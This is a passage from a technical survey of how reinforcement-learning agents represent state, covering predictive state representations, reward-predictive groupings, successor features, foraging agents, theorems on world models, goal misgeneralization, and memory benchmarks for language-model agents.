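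Ni and colleagues then compared three agents that used the same learning algorithm. One trained its summary only on values, another also predicted its next summary (self-prediction), and the third predicted its next observation instead. Self-prediction did clearly better than training on values alone for three of the four robots, but not for the humanoid. The researchers also added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each observation. As this noise grew, predicting observations became much less effective than self-prediction. More surprisingly, the agent trained only on values did worst, although it didn't have to predict the noise.

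The ranking changed on the grid tasks, where the agent saw only part of the grid and earned a reward only on completing the task. Predicting observations worked best, followed by self-prediction and then values alone. The collapse problem may be one reason. Before the first reward, a constant summary is enough for both values and self-prediction, but an agent that predicts observations already benefits from remembering an empty cell, because this helps it predict what it will see there next time.

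Ni and colleagues suggest self-prediction for noisy tasks and observation prediction for tasks with rare rewards. They call this advice preliminary, and none of their tests used camera images.

### Choosing and learning the predictions

An agent that has to build a PSR from experience must find a set of core tests, which *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon, 2009) calls the discovery problem. It must also find the tests' weights, which is the learning problem. The three-cell example has two actions and five possible observations, so there are ten possible one-step tests and 10,000 four-step tests. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) defines a core test set as any set with the full rank and reserves the term "minimum" for one without spare tests. A designer can include more tests than necessary,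 but then the agent has more predictions to learn.

To estimate these probabilities, the agent has to carry out the tests. If it always goes left, it never learns what it would see on the right. If it chooses between two actions at random, it carries out a particular sequence of ten actions only once in 1,024 attempts on average. It also has to start each test from the right history, and a test that starts with both berries uneaten can only be tried at the beginning of an episode. Littman and colleagues also point out that the observations depend on the agent's behaviour, so simple methods that learn by counting passive observations cannot be applied directly.

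These difficulties have limited the use of PSRs. Schlegel and colleagues attribute the limited use to complicated training algorithms that do not work well in practice. They also note that later researchers have combined PSRs with recurrent networks.

An agent may also use much of its capacity on irrelevant observations. Suppose the corridor has a lamp that has nothing to do with the berries. If the lamp comes on at random at each step, it adds nothing to a PSR, because the probability that it will be on never changes. But if it tends to stay on or off for a while, the PSR has to keep track of it, which can double the number of core tests. Even pure noise hinders a trained network, as Ni and colleagues' experiments showed, because the network first has to learn that it cannot predict the noise.

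Nobody has a general method for deciding which predictions are worth making. The choice can matter a great deal, as it did in Nasir and colleagues' 2026 experiments with agents that predicted descriptions of their own situation.

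## How the choice of state affects generalisation

The more situations an agent's state distinguishes, the less experience the agent has of each one. When ten cells with berries surround C and the state records which berries the agent has eaten, each berry cell has 512 versions, one for every combination of the other nine berries. With a table, the agent has to learn about each version separately, just as it does for each cell.

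Some of these versions are interchangeable. Every end leads back to C, so when the same berries are gone, future rewards don't depend on which end the agent is at. Merging all situations that give the same rewards for every sequence of actions reduces the 6,144 reachable states to 2,046, and the eight states in the three-cell example to six. The agent still has to remember which berries it has eaten, but it no longer has to learn about each end separately.

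### Grouping situations by what follows them

*Using Predictive Representations to Improve Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Rafols, Ring and colleagues, 2005) tested the idea that an agent generalises particularly well if its state consists of predictions about possible future experience. Three agents had to find their way around a grid, and each stored what it learned in a table. One table was based on explicit states, another on the agent's history and the third on predictions. The agent that used predictions learned much faster than the other two.

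All three agents used tables, so none could apply what it learned in one entry to another. Any generalisation probably came from situations with the same predictions sharing an entry. For example, if an agent predicts a wall ahead in two corridors, it can learn to turn in one and then do the same in the other. This helps only if turning is right in both places. If one wall has a door the agent can open, the agent needs a further prediction to tell the corridors apart.

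Which predictions to preserve therefore matters. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare states that preserve values with states that preserve rewards. They call a representation φ *reward-predictive* if it predicts the expected reward at every future step, whatever actions the agent takes:

E[rₜ | s, a₁, …, aₜ] = gₜ(φ(s), a₁, …, aₜ)

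The functions g₁, g₂, … depend only on φ(s) and the actions. In the main example, the agent moves around a three-by-three grid and earns a reward of 1 for entering the right-hand column. The row doesn't affect the reward, so φ can merge the nine cells into three columns. An agent that starts in the left-hand column and moves right, down and right gets rewards of 0, 0 and 1 in both the full grid and the merged one.

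If φ only has to preserve the best action, it can merge all nine cells, because moving right is always best. But this single state is useless if a later task puts the reward in the middle column, because the best move then depends on which side the agent is on. Using one state for each of the three columns works for both tasks.

Preserving the values of one policy can also fail. Lehnert and Littman describe a task in which two states have the same action values under random behaviour but different best actions. Suppose, for example, that in both states A and B, button a leads to a room that gives 0.75 per step. In A, button b leads to a room that gives 0.5 per step, whichever button the agent presses there. In B, button b leads to a room where pressing a gives 1 and pressing b gives nothing.

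| With γ = 0.9 | Value of a | Value of b if the agent then presses at random | Value of b if the agent then presses the better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 6.75 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| State B | 6.75 | 4.5 | 9 |

An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random has no reason to separate A from B. If it merges them, it has to press the same button in both and loses 2.25 in one. A reward-predictive state distinguishes them because pressing b, a, a gives rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 from A and 0, 1, 1 from B.

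Lehnert and Littman prove that the agent can find the right groups without testing every sequence of actions. Predictions about a single policy are enough, provided the policy depends only on the groups. Two states can share a group if each action gives the same immediate reward and the same successor features in both, where the features are the groups themselves. If this condition holds for one policy that depends only on the groups, it holds for all such policies, and the agent can then use the groups to value any of them.

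In an experiment on the three-by-three grid, the algorithm gave each cell a random list of numbers and adjusted the lists until they supported the predictions. Cells in the same column ended up with similar lists, although the algorithm had no information about columns. In a larger grid with a puddle to avoid, the agent had to compress 100 cells into 80 numbers, and it grouped only neighbouring cells. Its position affected nearly all its future rewards, so it could discard little information about where it was.

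An agent that represents states as lists of numbers, rather than sorting them into separate groups, can also merge states whose rewards agree only on average. In another example, one state leads to a reward of 0.5 at every step, while the other leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 at every step or to no reward. Both have the same expected rewards, so a reward-predictive representation may merge them. This is harmless if the goal is only to maximise expected total reward, but not if it is to avoid ending up with nothing.

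### Testing the groups on new tasks

*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) tests whether such groups remain useful when both the rewards and the effects of actions change. It begins with tasks that have nine states, few enough to try all 21,147 possible ways of grouping them.

They scored each grouping on one randomly chosen task, either by the total reward an agent could earn using it or by how accurately it predicted rewards over ten random moves. They then tested the top 5% by each measure on the other tasks. Agents using the groupings that best predicted rewards earned more on average than agents using the groupings that had earned the most reward on the first task. This held for variants of the column task, for 100 random tasks built from the same hidden grouping, and for grids with different walls and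 reward locations.

The advantage shrank in the grids with walls when the researchers allowed only three groups. An agent usually has to know where it is to get around walls, so no division into three groups worked well. These tests also did not measure how fast an agent learns, because the researchers computed the best policy for each compressed task directly. A grouping that kept all nine states separate therefore had no disadvantage.

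In the next experiment, each of 20 tasks had nine states, which one of two hidden groupings reduced to three. The agent kept a collection of groupings and decided for each task whether to reuse one or add another. When it judged groupings by how well they predicted rewards, it kept two and correctly inferred that one applied to about 75% of the tasks. When it judged them by reward earned, it needed at least four or five to perform optimally, because a grouping that suited one task often failed on the next. The agent had full information about each task, so this experiment did not test learning from experience either.

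In a third experiment, the agent worked through five mazes, each on a ten-by-ten grid. The mazes used two mirror-image layouts, and each had an irrelevant feature that changed at random. In some mazes every cell could be light or dark, and in others the cells on the right could be red, green or blue. Either way, the maze had 200 states, though only the 100 positions mattered. The agent saw only a number from 0 to 199, so it could not tell from its input when two numbers stood for the same place.

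The agent spent 200 episodes on each maze and then looked for a way to group the states. The reward-predictive agent learned to ignore light and dark in the first maze and colour in the second. From the third maze onwards it reused these groupings, which it could do even when the layout was different because a grouping specifies only which states are equivalent. It reached the goal in fewer steps on average than ordinary Q-learning. An agent that grouped states by their Q-values reused a grouping only in the third maze, which was identical to the first.

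Reusing successor features made learning slower overall in these mazes, because they predict where an old policy will go in an old maze, and the mirror-image maze requires different moves. The reward-predictive agent also had an advantage in a task based on playing guitar scales. The same note occurs at several places on the fretboard, so the agent grouped these places by note. In one run, it could play a second scale correctly after ten episodes, while an agent that reused its old successor features could not.

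The mazes suited this method because each had a feature the agent could safely ignore. Lehnert and colleagues point out that a grouping from a light-and-dark maze does not help in a coloured one. The agent also had to learn each new kind of maze without grouping states at first, because grouping too early could merge states that should stay separate. With berries, a grouping that ignores what the agent has eaten would be harmful, even if it had worked well in earlier tasks where rewards never ran out.

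These experiments used small tables. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) extends the approach to deep networks and reports much faster learning in visual control tasks, where the input has far more dimensions. It also examines when an agent can reuse a representation without retraining it.

### From short journeys to long ones

An agent may also have to generalise to a larger version of the same task. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) illustrates this with a version of the children's game in which a player searches for an object while someone calls out "warm" or "cold". The agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid. It does not see its position and learns only whether each move took it closer to the goal (warm) or further away (cold).

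During training, the agent starts within three steps of the goal, so there are only 24 possible starting cells. In the tests it starts farther away, for example 10, 50 or 100 steps from the goal, in cells that never occur in training. A table of the best move for each cell would therefore be useless at the start of a test, even if the agent could see its position.

The agent does not need to know its position. If moving up is warm and moving right is cold, going up again is a good choice whether the goal is three steps away or fifty. Mustakim and Lehnert show that eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, are enough for the agent to reach the goal in nearly the shortest possible time. It loses a little time at the start because it needs at least two moves to find out which way to go.

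Their experiment uses the last few moves and the responses to them as the abstract state, instead of these eight states. Each step has four possible moves and two possible responses, so a record of one step has 8 possible values and a record of four steps has up to 4,096. For every record that could occur in training, the researchers counted how often each move was the best one. In the tests, the agent chose each move with probability proportional to its count. If a record had not occurred in training, the agent moved completely at random.

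Agents that started 50 steps from the goal made many more mistakes with one- or two-step records than with four-step records. Performance worsened again with records longer than four steps. The agents rarely chose wrongly when they recognised a record, but long records were more often new to them. A long record gives more information about the agent's exact position near the goal, which does not help far away. With records of a suitable length, the number of mistakes grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the goal.

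A very long window therefore has another drawback besides the number of possible windows: it can make familiar situations look new.

### What the theorem proves

Mustakim and Lehnert support the experiment with a theorem about any task of this kind and any abstraction φ. It limits how much less the agent earns in the test than it would with the best possible policy:

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [ eᵣ + dᵣ + (γ/2) Vmax (eₚ + dₚ) ]

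where Vmax is the largest possible value. The terms eᵣ and eₚ are the *approximation error*, the errors in predicted rewards and transitions that arise because φ merges situations that are not quite the same. The terms dᵣ and dₚ are the *estimation error*, the differences in rewards and transitions between the training task and the test task after φ has compressed both. The sum has two parts. One weights the errors by how often the best policy would visit each situation in the test, and the other by how often the agent's own policy would.

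These weights are a form of successor representation, scaled to add up to 1. They allow more merging than a bound based on the worst error, because a large error in a rarely visited situation has little weight. In a long corridor, the agent can merge every cell except the goal. The merged state misrepresents the cell next to the goal, from which one step earns the reward, but the agent passes through that cell only once. How much the agent can merge also depends on the policy used to compute the weights. If that policy always walked away from the goal, the agent could merge the entire corridor, including the goal, without any apparent error.

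Adding abstract states can reduce the approximation error, but the agent then has more to learn and is more likely to meet unfamiliar states in the test. Mustakim and Lehnert estimate how often it meets them by assuming that its visits follow random distributions, drawn separately for training and testing. With n abstract states and T training steps, they expect the agent to spend a fraction (n − 1)/(T + n − 1) of the test in states it has never seen. For 1,000 steps, this is 0.7% with 8 states and 80% with 4,096. These figures are only illustrative, because visits in real training and test tasks are usually related.

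They combine this estimate with a term for the approximation error to argue that the total loss first falls and then rises as the number of states, n, grows. The argument for the initial fall is weaker. Their summary formula has an approximation error that shrinks as 1/n^|A|, where |A| is the number of actions, but the lemma behind it gives the much slower rate of 1/n^(1/|A|) for rewards. For transitions, the lemma's bound does not shrink towards zero as n grows. The experiment with different record lengths is better evidence that an intermediate number of states is best.

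The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the loss, which can be very loose. Suppose the goal is straight ahead and the abstract state records only that fact. If training episodes start one, two or three steps from the goal equally often, half of all steps reach it. In a test that starts 50 steps away, only one step in 50 does. The compressed tasks therefore have different transition probabilities, although walking straight ahead is best in both. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a transition error of about 0.11 in both parts of the sum raises the limit to 10, the most any agent could lose.

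Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that a small, finite set of abstract states is necessary for generalising to more complex tasks. An upper limit cannot prove this, since an agent may do much better than the limit. Their claim is more convincing for agents that use tables, because these agents learn nothing about states they have not visited. A neural network might respond sensibly to an unfamiliar record because it resembles a familiar one.

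The results explain why a good abstraction would help, but not how an agent could find one. The theorem takes φ as given, and Mustakim and Lehnert leave the problem of finding the eight directions to future research. Even in their experiment, the agent did not learn by trial and error, because they used the true positions to work out the best moves.

### Rewards that successor features cannot express

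Successor features let an agent reuse predictions when the reward changes, but only if the new reward is a weighted sum of the features. Many rewards meet this condition. With one-hot features, every reward that depends only on the current state qualifies, because each state can have its own weight. A reward that depends on a product or a threshold at a single step also qualifies if the designer adds that quantity as a feature.

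The restriction matters when the benefit depends on a total that builds up over time. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three workers are assigned to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A worker's average daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by 1 minus the worker's skill. The most skilled worker (skill 0.75) receives 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task (toxicity 70). The harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day or 400 units in a month.

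If each worker always does the task that suits their skill, the average daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, all below 25. But over 30 days the first worker receives 525, well above 400. Sharing the most toxic task would reduce this total, but the second worker would receive 28 units on each day spent on it. The best schedule therefore depends on whether the employer considers daily doses, monthly doses or both.

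An agent with successor features can account for the daily harm by treating it as a feature and adding it up. It cannot calculate the monthly harm this way, because the harm from a total of 525 is not the sum of the harms from 30 daily doses. Successor features also record only expected totals. An expected total of 400 could mean 400 every month, or a total equally likely to be 0 or 800. An agent that adds up expected features cannot distinguish the two, although they carry very different risks.

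Mertens and colleagues trained agents with different objectives on a simulated version of this problem, in which the doses also varied at random. The agent trained only on daily harm kept the workers in their usual jobs. The agent trained on the harm from each month's total moved them between jobs and kept all three close to 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The agent trained on the harm from long-run average totals protected the two more skilled workers and left the third with a high dose. An agent that combined all three objectives, using a general search method, did the same. The researchers used only three training runs per method and present the experiment as an illustration.

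The berry has the same structure. Ignoring discounting, the total reward from L is 1 if the agent visits at least once, so it is not proportional to the number of visits. For a diminishing reward with a starting value of 1, the total after n visits is (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ), which levels off as n grows. The first-occupancy and λ representations handle these curves by changing how they count visits, but they do not handle every curve.

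For other non-linear objectives, the usual remedy is to add the accumulated reward to the state. In the example, the agent would need to know each worker's dose so far. The agent can then choose well, but this splits its experience again, since the same assignment of workers now occurs with many different totals. Mertens and colleagues also point to work on predicting the whole distribution of future features instead of their average, which lets an agent account for risk.

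### Agents trained before the reward is known

*Zero-shot* reinforcement learning takes reuse further. The agent first explores without any task reward and learns general predictions about its environment. It then receives a reward function and must act well without further training. Mertens and colleagues describe one such method, the *forward-backward representation*, which can approximate the best policy for any reward defined on the states, under certain conditions.

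Defining rewards on the states becomes a problem if the agent sees only part of the situation. In the button task, a zero-shot agent without memory could learn exactly how often each policy visits "blank", but the designer could not specify a reward for pressing only on the third step, because the agent's states do not record the step number. Adding a counter to the state lets the designer attach the reward to that step.

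Learning what to remember is harder for a zero-shot agent than for one whose task is known in advance. Without a reward, the zero-shot agent cannot use reward-predictive groups to decide which distinctions to drop. If it learns by predicting observations instead, nothing trains it to remember eating a berry that it cannot see.

If the designer knows in advance that rewards are consumable, the agent can avoid this problem with a first-occupancy table and a separate list of the remaining rewards.

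## What trained agents can be expected to learn

An agent that sees only the labels L, C and R cannot learn to make going right depend on whether it has already eaten the left berry, because the labels don't record this. We can predict that without training the agent. It is harder to predict what an agent will learn if its state records which berries it has eaten. Such an agent can learn to fetch both berries, but whether it does depends on whether training rewards it for using the record. If the berries later start to grow back, its behaviour will depend on what it learned before then.

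Training rewards success, and several representations may lead to the same success. For example, the agents that kept time by moving their gaze earned their rewards without an internal clock. Predicting what an agent will learn therefore requires considering all the representations that would do equally well on its training tasks, not only the one the designer had in mind.

### When to leave a patch

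Foraging is a useful test because the best behaviour is known. Under Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, an animal should leave a patch of food when the patch's yield falls to the average for the environment, including travel time between patches.

To see why, let G(t) be the total reward from staying in a patch for t steps, and let τ be the travel time. The average reward per step is then G(t)/(t + τ), and it is highest when

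G′(t) = G(t)/(t + τ)

The left side is the patch's current rate and the right side is the average. As long as the next step in the patch gives more than the average, staying raises the average.

Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, tested whether trained agents behave this way. Their simulated world had two patches, each with a reward that started at 1/30 per step and fell by about 1% with each step the agent spent there. Entering one patch refilled the other. The theorem's leaving time is about 86 steps if travel between them takes 50 steps, and about 115 if it takes 100.

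The researchers trained twelve agents with LSTM memories, three at each of four discount factors. The distance between the patches varied from episode to episode. All the agents learned to leave before a patch was empty, and they stayed about 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between the patches. On average, they left 15.8 steps later than the theorem prescribes. This comparison is slightly lenient because it uses the average reward each agent actually earned, and staying too long lowers that average, which makes a late departure look more reasonable.

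Most of the delay came from discounting. The theorem gives the leaving times that maximise average reward per step, whereas these agents maximised a discounted sum. Leaving means several steps without reward, so discounting reduces the next patch's reward more than the reward from staying one more step. Wispinski and colleagues calculated the best leaving times with discounting, and the agents left an average of 0.9 steps later than these (standard error 2.8). The twelve agents were too few to rule out an average error of about five steps in either direction.

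Animals and people tend to stay too long in laboratory versions of the task. Moskovitz and colleagues suggested that an overly large λ could explain this, but discounting may also explain it. Wispinski and colleagues cite experiments in which accounting for discounting or attitudes to risk considerably reduced the gap between observed and optimal behavior.

The experiment does not show how much memory contributed, since all twelve agents had an LSTM. Each patch changed from white to black as its reward ran down, so an agent could see how much was left without remembering its visit. The colour removed the aliasing that makes diminishing rewards difficult for agents that see only a state label. The agents still had to adjust to the distance between patches, but their sensors also measured distances to objects in view.

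The researchers also examined the networks' internal activity. In the agent they describe in detail, the activity of some LSTM units rose during each stay, and it rose faster before early departures. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of foraging monkeys show a similar pattern. When the patches were further apart, the units' activity rose further before the agent left. These patterns fit a theory in which evidence for leaving builds up until it reaches a threshold, but Wispinski and colleagues caution that neither the agents nor the animals necessarily decide this way. An internal clock that ran fast on some visits could produce much the same activity.

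### Recovering a model from behaviour

These agents trained on one kind of task. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is competent at a wide range of tasks, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment, meaning the probability of each next state after each action.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The most important assumption is that the agent sees the complete environment state.

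The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth* is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem does not depend on how the agent was built or trained.

The method gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and that the hatch then closes again. The agent can either raise its left arm and then open the hatch at most k times in 100 pulls, or raise its right arm and then open it more than k times. Its first movement shows which goal it has chosen. A perfectly competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches 30, so an observer can find the probability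 that the lever works, 30/100, without looking inside the agent.

In general, if P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and goals of depth 101, the error in the estimate is at most 0.065 if the agent is perfect and 0.092 if it succeeds half as often as it could. The estimate becomes more accurate with depth, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.001 and a perfect agent, the limit is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent's model may assign the event zero probability.

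An agent that looks only one step ahead does not need such a model. Suppose it has two levers and always pulls the one more likely to open the hatch on the next step. It acts the same way whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot use such an agent's behaviour to put useful bounds on any transition probability, even if the agent always chooses correctly.

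In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. The error fell as the agents became competent at longer goals. This suggests that the result does not require agents to be competent at every goal, at least in small environments.

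The theorem does not apply to the berries, even if the agent can see them. An eaten berry never returns, so the agent cannot go back to any state in which that berry was present. The theorem does apply to the button task if the trials repeat and the agent can see the step number. If all three steps look blank, the theorem's assumption of full observability fails.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may act at random. The extension requires δ < ½, because an agent that succeeds at half the maximum rate could choose between the two goals by coin flip, and its choices would reveal nothing.

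The extension covers less than its title may suggest, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. If the hatch is behind a wall and the agent sees nothing, it still has to know how often the lever works to choose well between "at most k" and "more than k". After choosing, it can act at random, because the goal has no deadline and random actions will eventually produce the 100 pulls. The agent may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

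Such an agent must know how its world works, but not necessarily what situation it is in. The berry task requires knowing the situation as well. An agent may know that eating removes a berry and still go to the wrong end because it has lost track of which one it ate. Cifuentes notes that an agent that always sees the same thing can be optimal without any model of the hidden world if its goals refer only to observations.

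### Trees that run out

An agent with all the necessary information may still learn a rule that stops working when conditions change. In Tree Gridworld, an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent earns a reward for chopping down trees. New trees grow more slowly when fewer are left, and very slowly when none are left. The agent sees the whole grid and never stops learning.

At first, the agent's reward rises as it gets better at chopping. It then chops so fast that the trees disappear and its reward collapses. After a long time, it learns to leave the trees alone when only one to three remain, and both the trees and its reward recover. When the minimum regrowth rate is zero, the agent still destroys all the trees, and they cannot grow back.

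The paper attributes this to the range of goals that fit the agent's early experience, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. The agent's experience up to the first peak in reward did not indicate which of these goals would serve it later.

Suppose there are 20 trees, and each step adds new trees equal to 10% of those standing. An agent that chops two trees per step can continue forever, while one that chops three runs out during the twelfth step, after chopping about 35 in total. The slower agent overtakes it only at step 18, so the faster agent always looks better in ten-step episodes.

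Which policy is better depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, chopping two trees per step has a value of 20, and chopping three until they run out has a value of about 21. The agent that chops three is then doing what its objective rewards, even if the designer wanted the forest to survive. With γ = 0.99, the values are 200 and about 33, so using up the trees is far worse.

In Tree Gridworld the agent could see how many trees were left, so the problem was not its representation, and more experience eventually corrected its behaviour. If it had seen only whether a tree was directly in front of it, the last tree would have looked the same as one of twenty. Without memory, it could not then have learned to spare only the last few, however much experience it had.

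*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar failure in a grid whose state includes the coordinates of both the agent and its goal. If the goal stays in one place throughout training, an agent can succeed by learning to go there and ignoring the goal's coordinates. If the goal later moves, the agent may still go to the old location. Moving the goal during training would make the coordinates useful. Richens and colleagues' theorem does not rule out such an agent, because the agent is competent only at the goal it practised.

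### Language models with their history in view

A language-model agent gets a different input for each history as long as the full transcript of its past observations and actions fits in the model's context window, so it has the information to tell those histories apart. But it still has to infer the current situation from the events in the transcript. After many trips among ten berries, for example, it has to work out which berries remain. A list of the remaining berries would make its next decision much easier.

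*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark that tests how well agents use what happened earlier. It has 701 tasks in shopping, group travel, web search, mathematics and physics. Each task consists of several subtasks in separate sessions, and later subtasks depend on earlier results. For example, an agent that has bought a television must later choose a stand that fits it.

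Four models that received their entire earlier history completed 9% to 19% of the tasks, averaged over the five areas. Agents with various memory and retrieval systems completed 12% to 20%. No agent completed any of the group travel tasks, in which several people join a trip one after another and make requests that refer to one another's plans.

The travel tasks show most clearly that having the history is not enough. Agents that could see the full history satisfied 48% of requests at the shallowest of five levels of dependence on earlier choices, but only 15% at the deepest. Each figure counts only cases where the agent had satisfied the preceding requests, so the decline does not simply reflect earlier mistakes. Multiplying the five rates gives a less than one in a thousand chance of satisfying a whole chain of requests.

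He and colleagues conclude that the agents struggled to reason about the accumulated information and keep track of the situation. They also gave agents the correct results of earlier subtasks and short summaries of how to obtain them. Success in mathematics rose by 16 percentage points from 26%, but success in shopping rose by less than two points from 1%. Since most attempts still failed, poor recall cannot be the only problem. Some of the mathematics may have been too hard for the model.

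The all-or-nothing success rate also doesn't measure partial progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied an average of 44% of the requests in each traveller's plan, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 89%, but both had a success rate of zero on the travel tasks. Most of the models in this study were small or are no longer the newest, so their scores are not a good guide to what current models can do.

*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on a task that separates seeing the evidence from putting it together. The model has to identify a handwritten digit but sees only a small square window of the image at a time, which it can move up, down, left or right before it answers. A harder version has two digits side by side. The paper tests ten models on 100 images of each kind.

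The models identified 83% to 99% of single digits when they saw the whole image. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, identified 75% of single digits and 47% of pairs in an ordinary conversation that kept all its earlier glimpses. Two older Gemini models identified 18% and 28% of pairs, so these scores may also soon be out of date.

In another test, the models received at every step all their past glimpses and a log of their moves. The researchers then put the same glimpses in their correct places on a single picture and asked the models for a new answer.

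| Model | Whole image: one digit / two | Glimpses in order: one digit / two | Same glimpses on one picture: one digit / two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98% / 97% | 65% / 22% | 74% / 41% |
| Claude 5 Fable | 95% / 89% | 47% / 15% | 74% / 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% / 82% | 37% / 1% | 49% / 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, more reasoning | 92% / 79% | 56% / 29% | 68% / 59% |

The glimpses were the same in the last two columns, so the improvement came from arranging them into a picture. The picture is a simple form of tracked state because it shows what the agent has seen so far, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct the path of the window. It did not help GPT-5.6 Sol with two digits at its normal setting, because the model usually stopped after seeing only about a third of the writing. With more reasoning, it explored further and made better use of the picture.

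Even a written summary can fail if the agent records the wrong conclusion. Toh and colleagues found that when models kept notes instead of images, they often held on to an early mistake about a digit despite later evidence against it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing several possible conclusions, each with a probability. For example, if an online service repeatedly fails to respond, the agent records that the service may have broken down and that it may be temporarily limiting requests, so the agent has a reason to try again.

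When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion, their method changes its probability p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

up to a maximum of 0.99. Liao and colleagues report better average results than existing memory methods on tests of long conversations and simulated household tasks. However, the formula treats each piece of evidence as independent. Starting from zero, five failures with a strength of 0.4 raise the probability of a breakdown to 0.92, even if all five have the same temporary cause.

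Some models can build a better state for themselves. When Toh and colleagues let Gemini 3.7 Flash write and run programs, it often wrote one that assembled its glimpses into a picture, without being told to. It also explored for longer, and its accuracy rose to 88% for one digit and 63% for two. GPT-5.6 Terra also worked out how to build such a picture and saved the instructions in a memory that lasted from one image to the next, but it followed them in only about 2% of later attempts, and its accuracy hardly changed.
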